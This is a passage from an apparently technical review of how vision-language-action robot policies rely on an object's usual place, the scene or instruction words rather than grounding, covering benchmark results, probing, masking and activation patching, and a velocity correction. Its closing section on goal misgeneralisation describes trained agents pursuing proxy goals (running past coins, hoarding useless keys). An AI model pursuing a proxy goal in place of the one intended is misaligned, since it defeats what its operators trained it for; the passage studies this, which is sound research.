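Emukpere and colleagues also varied how widely the objects were scattered in both training and testing. SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of trials when each object stayed within a 4 by 6 cm region, and in 2% when objects could be anywhere on the table. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help.

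They conclude that the policies could still grasp but could no longer select the right object. The results with scattered objects support this only in part. When a single object was placed anywhere on the table, SmolVLA had nothing to select but still succeeded in only 15% of trials, so finding and grasping an object at an arbitrary point was evidently hard too. The test with new pairings is better evidence for a problem with selection, because the objects were still in familiar places.

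OpenVLA depended on place in a cruder way. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, put the target object of each LIBERO pick-and-place task in six standard positions and ran ten trials per task and position. OpenVLA succeeded only in the two positions where the target had been during training, and never in more than half of the trials. Removing all the other objects made almost no difference, and the success rate in four entirely new positions was zero. Wherever the object was, the arm went straight to one of the two training positions, apparently at random.

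The 50% ceiling probably doesn't apply to OpenVLA on the standard benchmark, where Zhou and colleagues report scores above 70% for every family of VLA. Pang and colleagues did not load the benchmark's saved starting states, so the objects, the bin and the gripper started in slightly different positions. This change may have made OpenVLA choose less reliably between the two places.

Some policies can still succeed after an object moves. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units in the simulator's coordinates, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. If these units are metres, as the sizes of LIBERO's regions suggest, the policies tolerated shifts of many centimetres. When positions changed in LIBERO's "goal" tasks, which include turning on a stove, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two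 policies never succeeded.

### Changing the instruction

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction about the salad dressing with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the bottle. This result was qualitative, like that of the test with the missing bottle, but it suggests that seeing a familiar scene was enough to start the usual task.

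Many benchmarks test language understanding by rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. A policy that ignores the instruction can still score very well on this test because the new wording doesn't affect it, so a high score alone isn't evidence of understanding. Testing understanding also requires instructions that ask for a different task. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that a recent VLA succeeded in 93% of LIBERO-PRO trials with reworded instructions and 21% with changed tasks.

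A policy can also respond to the words without connecting them to what the cameras show. In one BeTTER task, the robot had to choose between a red and a blue object, one above the other. The red object was the lower one whenever a training instruction asked for it, but the upper one in the test. Another test used "top" and "bottom" with a layout that had not appeared with those words in training. The table shows how often each policy grasped the correct object; choosing at random would give 50%.

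| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 was perfect with position words and almost always wrong with colour words. One rule explains both results: each word triggers the movement it was paired with in training. "Top" always means moving up, so the rule works in any layout. "Red" had been paired with moving down, so the policy moved down even when the red object was above. Being-H0.5 mostly went to the upper object, whatever the instruction. Neither policy showed visual grounding here, which would require finding the object in the current image that the word refers to.

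Details in an instruction may also have little effect. Guru and colleagues tested whether policies would pick up an object by a suitable part, such as a hot pan by its handle. Adding "by the handle" to the instruction, or leaving out any hint about the heat, hardly changed the success rates.

### Changing the rest of the scene

Removing or moving an object leaves most of the scene intact, so it is hard to tell whether a policy relies on the object's usual place or on the usual appearance of the whole scene. Vo and colleagues instead changed the surroundings by spreading sheets of coloured paper around a single object on the table, then asked for the object by its correct name. π0.5's success rate dropped to nearly zero in 50 trials. The object was fully visible and the instruction was correct, so the policy must have depended on the look of the table.

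Another BeTTER task shows how part of a scene can become a signal for a particular movement. In training, the robot always started with two burgers on the table, packed one, and then packed the fries. When the researchers started a trial with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went for the fries. One burger on the table had always meant that the first step was finished, and the policies relied on this instead of keeping track of what they had done.

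### What a high benchmark score shows

Standard LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks it was trained on, with the same instructions, objects and background. The objects start within regions only 2 to 5 cm wide, according to Emukpere and colleagues. A policy can therefore score well by following the object, its usual place, the scene, or a combination of them.

Scores on LIBERO and on its modified versions differ accordingly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such version with seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and object layouts. The table compares scores on the "goal" tasks. The standard LIBERO scores for π0 and π0.5 come from Emukpere and colleagues, so they may be for slightly different versions of these policies. The scores for SimpleMemVLA, a recent VLA with a memory of earlier images, come from *SimpleMemVLA* (2026).

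| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95% | New object positions (LIBERO-PRO) | 0% |
| π0.5 | 98% | New object positions (LIBERO-PRO) | 38% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 98% | Seven kinds of change combined (LIBERO-Plus) | 75% |

A high score on the standard test shows that the policy can move precisely enough to finish the task and can correct for small shifts. It doesn't show which cue guides those movements, or even that the policy benefits from its broader training. In an experiment in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a model that skipped the pretraining stage scored 97.4% on LIBERO, while one pretrained on both robot data and image-and-text data scored 97.2%. On CALVIN, a benchmark with an unfamiliar test environment, the pretrained model completed an average of 4.1 tasks in a row, compared with 3.7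 for the model that skipped pretraining.

Some of these weaknesses have become less severe. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the original OpenVLA scored 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus and a later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%. With changed layouts, the original scored 28.5% and the later variant 74.2%. Large changes in position remain difficult for some new policies. The VLA in *HABILIS Brain 0*, from September 2026, succeeded in only 18% of LIBERO-PRO trials with changed positions.

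Scores on "changed positions" tests are comparable only if the tests move the objects in the same way. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that even LIBERO-PRO contains two different position tests, and only one counts towards its leaderboard.

### Reaching the right object and failing to grasp it

In most of the failures described so far, the robot went to the wrong place or object. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found many in which the robot went to the right object but then failed to complete the task. Their test suite, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, with unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting objects. They ran each policy 72 times on each task.

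Fang and colleagues count a policy as having the correct intention if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. They compare how often this happens with how often the robot grasps the object and how often it completes the task.

| Policy | Correct intention | Grasped the object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, without earlier robot training | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
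| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Unlike Octo, the first four policies started from image-and-text models. Fang and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives a policy a good idea of what to do, but not the ability to do it reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

The policies approached the object so much more often than they completed the task that poor execution must explain many failures. It is less clear that the approaches show correct intentions, because many scenes contained only the object to be moved and the place to put it, so a policy could approach the right object without identifying it. In tasks that combined a distracting object with an indirect description, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetable" with a toy rabbit nearby, the fine-tuned π0 was scored as having the correct intention in only 38.9% of trials,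 compared with 99.0% in the original tasks. When the task was to move a carton of orange juice and the scene also contained an orange, all four policies that started from image-and-text models often disturbed a wrong object.

Changing only the destination also altered some grasp success rates by up to 40 points, even though the same object requires the same grasp whether it will go on a plate or on a keyboard. This is further evidence that the rest of the scene affects movements that shouldn't depend on it.

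### Is it fair to test a robot when no correct action exists?

A robot told to pick up a bottle that isn't there can't comply, and nothing in training taught it to refuse, because its demonstrations all showed someone completing a task. One could argue that its behaviour in such a test is arbitrary and isn't evidence of how it normally works. BeTTER partly accepts this, calling it "problematic" to treat such failures as definitive evidence of a breakdown in reasoning, because the test violates the premise of the task.

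The objection is right that grasping at an empty place is weak evidence of a general defect, but the result is still informative because the robot could have done many other things. If it repeatedly closes its gripper exactly where the bottle used to be, the remaining cues are enough to produce a complete grasp. A robot can also refuse after the same kind of training. Vo and colleagues added a separate model that finds the requested object and hides everything else from the policy. With this addition, versions of π0 and π0-FAST left the wrong object alone in about 95% of trials, although their demonstrations contained no refusals.

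The objection applies to the missing bottle, the meaningless instruction and the red block, and to a lesser extent to the missing ketchup. It doesn't apply when the requested object is present and the robot can reach it, as with the new pairings of objects and regions, the red and blue objects, the single burger and the coloured paper.

Two of LIBERO-PRO's tests also have a correct answer. According to *Harness VLA* (2026), one swaps or rearranges the objects but keeps the instruction, and the other changes the instruction to name another valid target or goal. The second test is fair only if the policy receives the new instruction. If the test software sent the old instruction but checked for the new goal, even a perfect policy would fail. *RageVLA* therefore reports scores separately by which instruction the policy received.

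Guru and colleagues went further and kept only scenes in which a planning program could complete the task. The planner's success proves that a suitable movement exists in each scene. But the planner had information about the scene that the policies lacked, so the camera images may not always be enough to find that movement.

Even excluding the tests that were impossible to pass, there were still severe failures, including SmolVLA's drop from 44% to zero. These failures are evidence that the robots depend on the object's usual place and the scene.

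### An empty-place control for the photograph

The photograph test included no trials on an empty belt, so we can't tell whether the robot reached for the picture or for the object's usual place. The grasps at empty spots where objects sat in training make this omission more important.

A blank screen would be a useful second control because the screen is itself a new object. If the robot reaches for the photograph but not for the blank screen or the empty belt, the picture affects whether it reaches. If it reaches equally often in all three cases, there is no evidence that it responded to the picture.

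The researchers could then move the photograph to a spot where the robot has practised picking up other objects but never a detergent bottle. A robot that follows the bottle's appearance would go to the photograph, and one that follows the place would go to where the bottles used to be.

Three trials per condition would not be enough. Suppose the robot reached in all three trials with the photograph and in none of the three with the empty belt. Even if the photograph made no difference, three reaches in six trials would all occur with the photograph one time in 20. Eight reaches in ten trials with the photograph and two in ten with the empty belt would be stronger evidence, since a split at least that favourable to the photograph would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

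## Does the policy recognise the object internally but fail to act on it?

When a robot reaches for the place where an object used to be, its movement doesn't show whether the policy failed to find the object. The network may not contain the object's new position, or it may contain it while the arm still makes the old movement. In the first case the policy has to learn to find objects, while in the second it already can and the problem is in how it controls the arm. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which failure occurred.

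### Reading information from a network and testing whether it matters

Most VLAs are transformers, networks that divide their input into pieces called tokens. A token can be a patch of a camera image, a word or part of a word from the instruction, or a slot for a future movement. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers.

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, a token gives a weight to every token it has access to, and the weights add up to 1. The layer then updates the token's numbers with a weighted average of information from those tokens. If the token for "bottle" gives large weights to the patches that show the bottle, the network has probably linked the word to the object. But the weights don't show how the policy used the information from those patches.

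A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these internal numbers while the policy stays fixed. For each possible answer, such as "milk" or "ketchup", the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers and picks the answer with the highest sum. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the numbers contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

Even if a probe can read an object's name from a policy's internal activations, the policy may not use that information. Suppose a layer's output had just two numbers, one for the object's usual place and one for its name, and the rest of the network used only the first number to decide where to move the arm. A probe could read the name perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would have no effect on the arm.

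Researchers have to interfere with information inside a policy to show that the policy uses it. In masking, they set chosen attention weights to zero, so that one group of tokens can't receive information from another, and check whether the robot moves differently. In activation patching, they copy activations, the numbers the network computes internally, from one run into another. For example, they might copy them from a run with the instruction "pick up the banana" into a run with "pick up the apple" and see whether the arm heads for the banana.

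### Policies that keep picking up the original object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the object named in the instruction changes. They used ten scenes from LIBERO's "object" tasks, in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Each scene contained the item from the original instruction and five alternatives, all visible, within reach and familiar from training. They also tested two of the policies on a real robot, with six layouts of six objects.

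The table shows how often each policy went for the requested object or the original one, and how often it completed the task with that object.

| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed task with it | Went for original object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
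| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, so learning to predict future images did not prevent the failure.

The policies still responded to language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the original "object" tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the "goal" tasks. The ten "goal" tasks share one scene, so without a usable instruction a policy can only guess among them, and 11.7% is close to the success rate expected from guessing. Each "object" scene had only one task in training, so the scene alone is often enough to identify the task.

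### What the probes detected

Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to identify the requested object. For each layer, they gave the probe the average of the instruction tokens' internal numbers. They used 60 combinations of scene and requested object in simulation and 36 on the real robot, holding some out of training to test the probes. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly before and after the policies were fine-tuned.

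This result is weaker than it sounds because the tokens came from instructions that differed only in the object they named. A probe could succeed by detecting the word "milk", even if the network hadn't identified which carton on the table was the milk. A probe trained on the words before the network combined them with the images would probably have done just as well. Jiang and colleagues also don't report the common control of training the same probe on arbitrary labels, which would show how well a probe can do through its own flexibility.

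The probes rule out the explanation that the network discards the requested name before it chooses a movement, but they don't show that it locates the object. Another set of probes identified the scene from the same instruction tokens, again almost perfectly. The words contained no information about the scene, so that information presumably came from the camera images.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, compared π0.5's internal state with the task the robot then did, rather than the one the instruction requested. They took 45 trials in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to do a different task from its training. For each trial, they computed the internal state that each of the ten training instructions would produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 trials, the state closest to π0.5's actual one came from the instruction for the task the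 robot did. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

To test whether this state controls the arm, they also replaced the state that π0.5's movement-generating part receives during one task with the state from another task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 trials without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, though, probably in part because the inserted state came from the start of a trial and did not change as the arm moved. The inserted state also included information from the other task's images, so the words alone may not have redirected the arm.

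### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether policies can locate the requested object in the image. The study began by recording where six VLAs first closed the gripper in five LIBERO "object" tasks.

One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. π0.5 closed it there in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42.

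This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the training place, because both were associated with that place. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the original scene and requested a different object. They chose five combinations of scene and request in which the requested object's current place, its training place, and the place of the scene's original target were all different.

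| Policy | Original target's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies mostly followed a scene shortcut, moving the arm where it had always gone in that scene, whatever the instruction. The three π policies mostly followed an instruction shortcut, moving the arm to where the named object had stood in training.

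### Attention that follows a moved object

Zhang and colleagues next measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to the image patches showing that object. They placed each of nine objects at six new positions and compared this attention with the average for the whole image.

In π0.5, attention from an object's name to the object after it was moved was 6.4 times the average. When the instruction named something else, the moved object received only 1.3 times the average, so its appearance alone does not explain the attention. In the other four policies measured, attention from the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. For example, when a wine bottle was moved, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5, but attention did not follow the bottle in π0 or π0-FAST.

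π0.5's attention also favoured the right object when the scene stayed the same and the request changed. The requested object received 4.5 times the average, the object standing at its training place 2.3 times, and the original target's place 1.0 times. Yet the gripper closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 trials.

### Blocking the two pathways

An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. In the grounding pathway, the image tokens take in information from the instruction, which can make the patches showing the requested object stand out. The movement tokens then take in information from those patches. In the direct pathway, the movement tokens take in information directly from the instruction.

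Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway by masking it, then repeated the test in which two objects swap places. If π0.5 locates the object but doesn't use its location, blocking the grounding pathway should change nothing. Blocking the direct pathway should send the arm to the moved object more often if that pathway carries the instruction shortcut.

The strict count of correct reaches excludes two of the five tasks. In those tasks, the moved object ended up where other objects had stood in training, so the arm could have reached it by repeating a movement it had learned.

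| Pathway blocked | Correct reaches (of 200 trials) | Closed at training place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

With the direct pathway blocked, completed tasks outnumber correct reaches because the completed count includes the two tasks that the strict count leaves out. A repeat with 250 trials per condition gave the same pattern. The policy made 35 correct reaches with nothing blocked, none with the grounding pathway blocked and 71 with the direct pathway blocked.

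π0.5 was therefore already using the object's current position to some extent, and something in the direct pathway usually outweighed it. This is much stronger evidence than the attention measurements or the probes, because the researchers changed the flow of information and the robot's behaviour changed with it.

In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked. With the grounding pathway blocked, it did so in 213 of 250, and most of the failures came from one task. These results make it less likely that masking sends the arm somewhere else merely because it puts the network in a state it never encountered in training.

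Since either pathway was usually enough in the original scenes, training gave π0.5 little reason to drop the shortcut.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the two pathways different instructions. The image tokens received the instruction to pick up the orange juice, and the movement tokens received one for a second object. The gripper then closed where the second object had been in training in 16 of 50 trials. It never closed there when the movement tokens received the orange juice instruction or no instruction. In a similar test with a can of soup, the second instruction had no more effect than removing the instruction, so the size of this effect depends on the object.

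π0 behaved differently from π0.5. Blocking either pathway produced no correct reaches by the strict count, which fits the finding that its attention doesn't follow moved objects. Two policies can therefore return to the same training place for different reasons, one because it doesn't locate the object and the other because a shortcut outweighs the location.

The two pathways are not fully separate, because the instruction's tokens in π0.5 also take in information from the images, which the direct pathway then carries along with the words. Blocking only the object's name in the direct pathway barely changed the number of correct reaches (30 instead of 29), but blocking the whole instruction there raised it to 64. The tokens for the other words must therefore carry part of the shortcut, perhaps because they have taken in information about the object.

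Activation patching supports this explanation. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, copied internal numbers between runs of three VLAs, including π0.5. In the early and middle layers, the token for the object's name determined which object the arm headed for. In later layers, other text tokens carried information about where to go, and in π0.5 so did the image tokens. When the researchers replaced the input to π0.5's movement-generating part in three neighbouring layers, the predicted path shifted more than 70% of the way towards the path for the other object. They measured this only for the first movements of a trial.

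### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the masking test into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity v, which specifies the next adjustment. The method also computes the velocity with each pathway blocked:

- g is v minus the velocity when the main camera's image tokens can't receive object names, so it measures the effect of the grounding pathway.
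- d is v minus the velocity when the movement tokens can't receive the instruction, so it measures the effect of the direct pathway.

The robot then uses a corrected velocity:

corrected velocity = v + 5g − d

In a made-up one-dimensional example, the object is to the right and its training position is to the left. The normal velocity is −2, or leftward. It would be −3 without the grounding pathway and +2 without the direct one, so g = 1 and d = −4. The corrected velocity is −2 + 5 + 4 = 7, so the arm moves right.

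On the ten LIBERO-PRO "object" tasks with changed positions, the correction raised π0.5's rate of correct reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% and its task completion rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The 22.0% includes reaches to places where other objects had stood in training. Excluding the tasks where this could happen, the rate of correct reaches rose from 14.0% to 46.4%. On the original LIBERO tasks, the success rate fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method needs no further training and no information about where the object is, but each call to the policy takes about 50% longer.

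The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the tasks and starting positions they later tested. But correct reaches also rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in trials that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those used to choose the factor, so the overlap doesn't explain the gain.

The correction can only strengthen a signal that already exists. It raised π0's rate of correct reaches from zero to 1.2%, and it didn't help π0.5 find the barbecue sauce on these tasks. The sauce received less attention from its own name than from the name of some other object. In a separate test on "goal" tasks, with objects more than 30 cm from their training places, the correction raised correct reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing g with a push towards the object's true position raised them to 81%, so a weak signal probably accounts for many of the remaining failures.

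Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction is less reliable. CAG, an existing method that does this, reduced π0.5's correct reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed instead on the butter, which was now where the soup had been during training.

The policy must also be able to carry out the movement once it is aiming at the right place. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this by supplying the target's position from outside. A person clicked on the target in the camera image or steered with direction keys, or a vision-language model pointed to it. The method then pushed the policy's movements towards that position without changing its parameters. On a real arm, the score of a version of π0.5 rose from 32% to 79%, counting a partial success as half. The policy could therefore already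 perform many of the movements it had failed to choose. Because the position came from outside, this doesn't show that the policy could recognise the object.

### Does π0.5 follow the scene or the instruction?

Jiang et al. and Zhang et al. ran similar tests on π0.5 and got apparently opposite results. Both left a LIBERO "object" scene unchanged but requested a different object in it. In Jiang et al.'s test, π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials, which suggests that it relied on the scene rather than the instruction. In Zhang et al.'s test, it went to the original target's location in only 18% of trials, and to the location where the requested object had been during training in 78.5%.

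The choice of objects explains part of the difference. The ten "object" tasks use only two training places, so the requested object's training place is often where the scene's original target stands. The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut then lead to the same object. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, while Jiang and colleagues used all five alternative objects in each of the ten scenes. Sorting the objects by training place, using the distances that Zhang and colleagues report, gives 20 such cases among those 50 combinations.

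This isn't enough to explain 86.5%. Even if π0.5 always went for the original target in those 20 combinations, it must also have done so in about 77.5% of trials with the other 30, assuming each combination had the same number of trials. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 18% in comparable cases.

The studies also measured behaviour differently. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, while Jiang and colleagues recorded committed approaches and attempts to handle an object. But π0.5 completed the original task in 69.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials, so most of these approaches can't have been brief detours.

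The two studies may have used different versions of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues used the LIBERO version released by Physical Intelligence. Jiang and colleagues used the same company's code, and public versions where these existed, but they don't name the version they tested. The success rates on the original "object" tasks are almost the same, 98.2% and 98.0%. This is compatible with a shared version but doesn't prove it, since two versions could perform equally well on familiar tasks and rely on different shortcuts.

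Chen and colleagues tested the official π0.5 in 381 trials with changed scenes or instructions. The robot repeated the scene's original task in 52% of trials and carried out another task from its training in 15%. It often switched to another task in the "goal" scene, where it had learned ten different tasks, but usually repeated the original task when that task was longer and had two parts.

So π0.5 has both shortcuts, and which one it follows depends at least partly on the tasks. It is still unclear which is stronger in the "object" scenes. To settle this, researchers could run one named version on all 50 combinations, record where the gripper first closes, and report the 20 ambiguous combinations separately.

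### What robot training does to inherited recognition

π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all start from PaliGemma, an image-and-text model that can locate named objects in pictures. Zhang and colleagues measured attention at three stages: in PaliGemma, after general training on robot data, and after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

In PaliGemma, attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. After general robot training, π0.5 still had this pattern at about the same strength, but in π0 and π0-FAST the attention had fallen below the image average. Fine-tuning on LIBERO did not remove the difference. The three policies share a starting model and had the same LIBERO demonstrations, so the difference probably comes from the general robot training, though the study doesn't identify which part.

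Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5's internal numbers for the same 60 combinations of scene and requested object before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the numbers were most similar when the requested object was the same, but afterwards, in the middle layers, they were most similar when the scene was the same. The researchers then summarised the numbers in each layer as 12 patterns. From the second analysed layer onwards, fine-tuning made all 12 depend more on the scene and less on the requested object. The researchers found a similar shift in GR00T N1.7.

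The two findings are compatible, because π0.5 can keep its ability to link a name to an object while the scene comes to dominate its internal state as a whole. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this shift causes the failures, and they didn't intervene to test whether it does.

In one case, π0.5's attention seems not to follow the request. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, attention stayed on the tomato sauce. But barbecue sauce is the object that π0.5 had trouble locating by name in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so this example may not be typical. After robot training, the same policy can still recognise some objects but not others.

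### Photographs remain untested

Neither study used photographs or reflections. No one appears to have tested whether a robot policy internally distinguishes a photograph of a bottle from a real one. Measuring attention from the word "bottle" wouldn't answer this, because a policy that recognises bottles should attend to both.

Researchers could train a probe on the image tokens to tell photographs on a screen from solid objects, then test it on new objects. Some of the real objects would need to be in front of a screen, since otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the screen's edges or glare. If the probe worked, they could use activation patching to test whether the difference affects the arm. They would copy the image tokens for a photographed bottle into a run with a real bottle in the same position, and check whether the robot still reached for it.

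## Is reaching for a picture a mistaken perception, a wrong goal or a memorised movement?

A robot that keeps reaching for a photograph of a bottle could be going wrong in three ways. It may be trying to reach real bottles and mistake the photograph for one. It may be trying to reach anything that looks like a bottle, solid or not. Or it may have no target, and repeat a movement from its demonstrations because the scene resembles them. The fix depends on which of these is happening. For example, better sensing would help a robot that mistakes the photograph for a bottle, but not one that reaches for anything that looks like a bottle.

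Research on goal misgeneralisation offers a way to tell these explanations apart. Most of it uses agents in simple video games, where researchers can move the target and watch where the agent goes.

### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning can fail in a new setting. The policy may no longer do anything sensible, which is a capability failure, or it may still act competently but as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training, which is goal misgeneralisation.

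To make "as if" precise, they compare two kinds of explanation for what the policy did, taken from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). One describes the policy as an agent, by what it tries to achieve, and the other describes it as a device, by the output it gives for each input.

Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Let R be a possible reward and d a possible device, and let η be the probability that an observer gives to each before seeing any behaviour. Then:

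p_agt(τ) = sum over all R of p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = sum over all d of p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The agent mixture, p_agt, is the probability of the trajectory τ under a policy that pursues some reward R, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The device mixture, p_dev, is the same average over devices. p_agt(τ | R) is commonly chosen to be proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories that collect more reward are more probable.

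A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new setting and its trajectories there have, on average, a higher p_agt than p_dev. Bayes' rule can then be used to infer which reward it seems to pursue, since the probability of a reward R given a trajectory τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as "low reward". This makes it hard to apply to the photograph on the conveyor belt. With no real bottle there, no policy can earn reward for packing bottles, so one that keeps still scores the same as one that reaches for the screen. The definition fits better when a real bottle is within reach and the robot goes for the picture instead.

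Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths across a 20 by 20 grid, generated by fixed rules rather than by a trained agent. Some paths headed for the goal's old square after the goal had moved. The formula gave these a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. Other paths imitated a memorised route. They wandered at random from a new starting square and followed the old route only if they happened to cross it. The formula gave these a probability of 6.7%. It therefore sorts clear cases correctly, but Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible η is hard to choose for complex environments and that the computation soon becomes intractable.

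### Why the starting position matters

A small calculation shows what we need before we can apply the formula to a robot arm. Suppose a table has ten places where the gripper might close. In each of five trials, the object is in a new place, but the gripper always closes where the object was during training.

For the agent mixture, we assume eleven equally likely goals: reaching the object, or reaching one of the ten places. We also assume that a policy achieves its goal 90% of the time. Only "reach the training place" fits the five trials well, so p_agt is about 1/11 × 0.9⁵, or 0.054.

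If the only device considered is one that closes the gripper at random, p_dev is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Starting from even odds, the probability that the arm is goal-directed is then 99.98%. If the devices are instead ten fixed movements, each with its own endpoint that it reaches 90% of the time, p_dev is 1/10 × 0.9⁵, or 0.059, and the probability drops to 48%. The arm's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the probability drops only because the observer considered that the arm might be replaying a movement.

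Starting the arm in a different position would distinguish a memorised movement from a fixed goal. A replayed movement would then end somewhere else, while a policy that moves towards a fixed place would correct its path and still arrive. More trials from the same starting position would not help, because both would end in the same place.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues also ran the first experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

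When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that share reduced it further. This fits a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which states that ordinary training can settle on a proxy goal when situations that separate it from the true goal are rare enough. The bottle-packing demonstrations presumably contained no photographs, so the robot's case corresponds to random placement in 0% of levels.

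In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random points in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

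So a little variation around the usual place may help much less than occasional variation across the whole level, although the two games also differ in other ways. LIBERO mostly has small variation around the usual place, and *ManipScope* (2026) observes that a policy trained there can learn to treat an object's name as a position.

In a third game, the proxy was keys, a means to the reward rather than a feature of the target. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

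The agent in this game also did something similar to a robot reaching for a photograph. The keys it had already collected appeared as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect those icons, leaving chests unopened. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent mistook the icons for keys in the maze or went for anything that looked like a key, and the robot's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way.

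### Two proxies in one agent

The training method in these games uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies.

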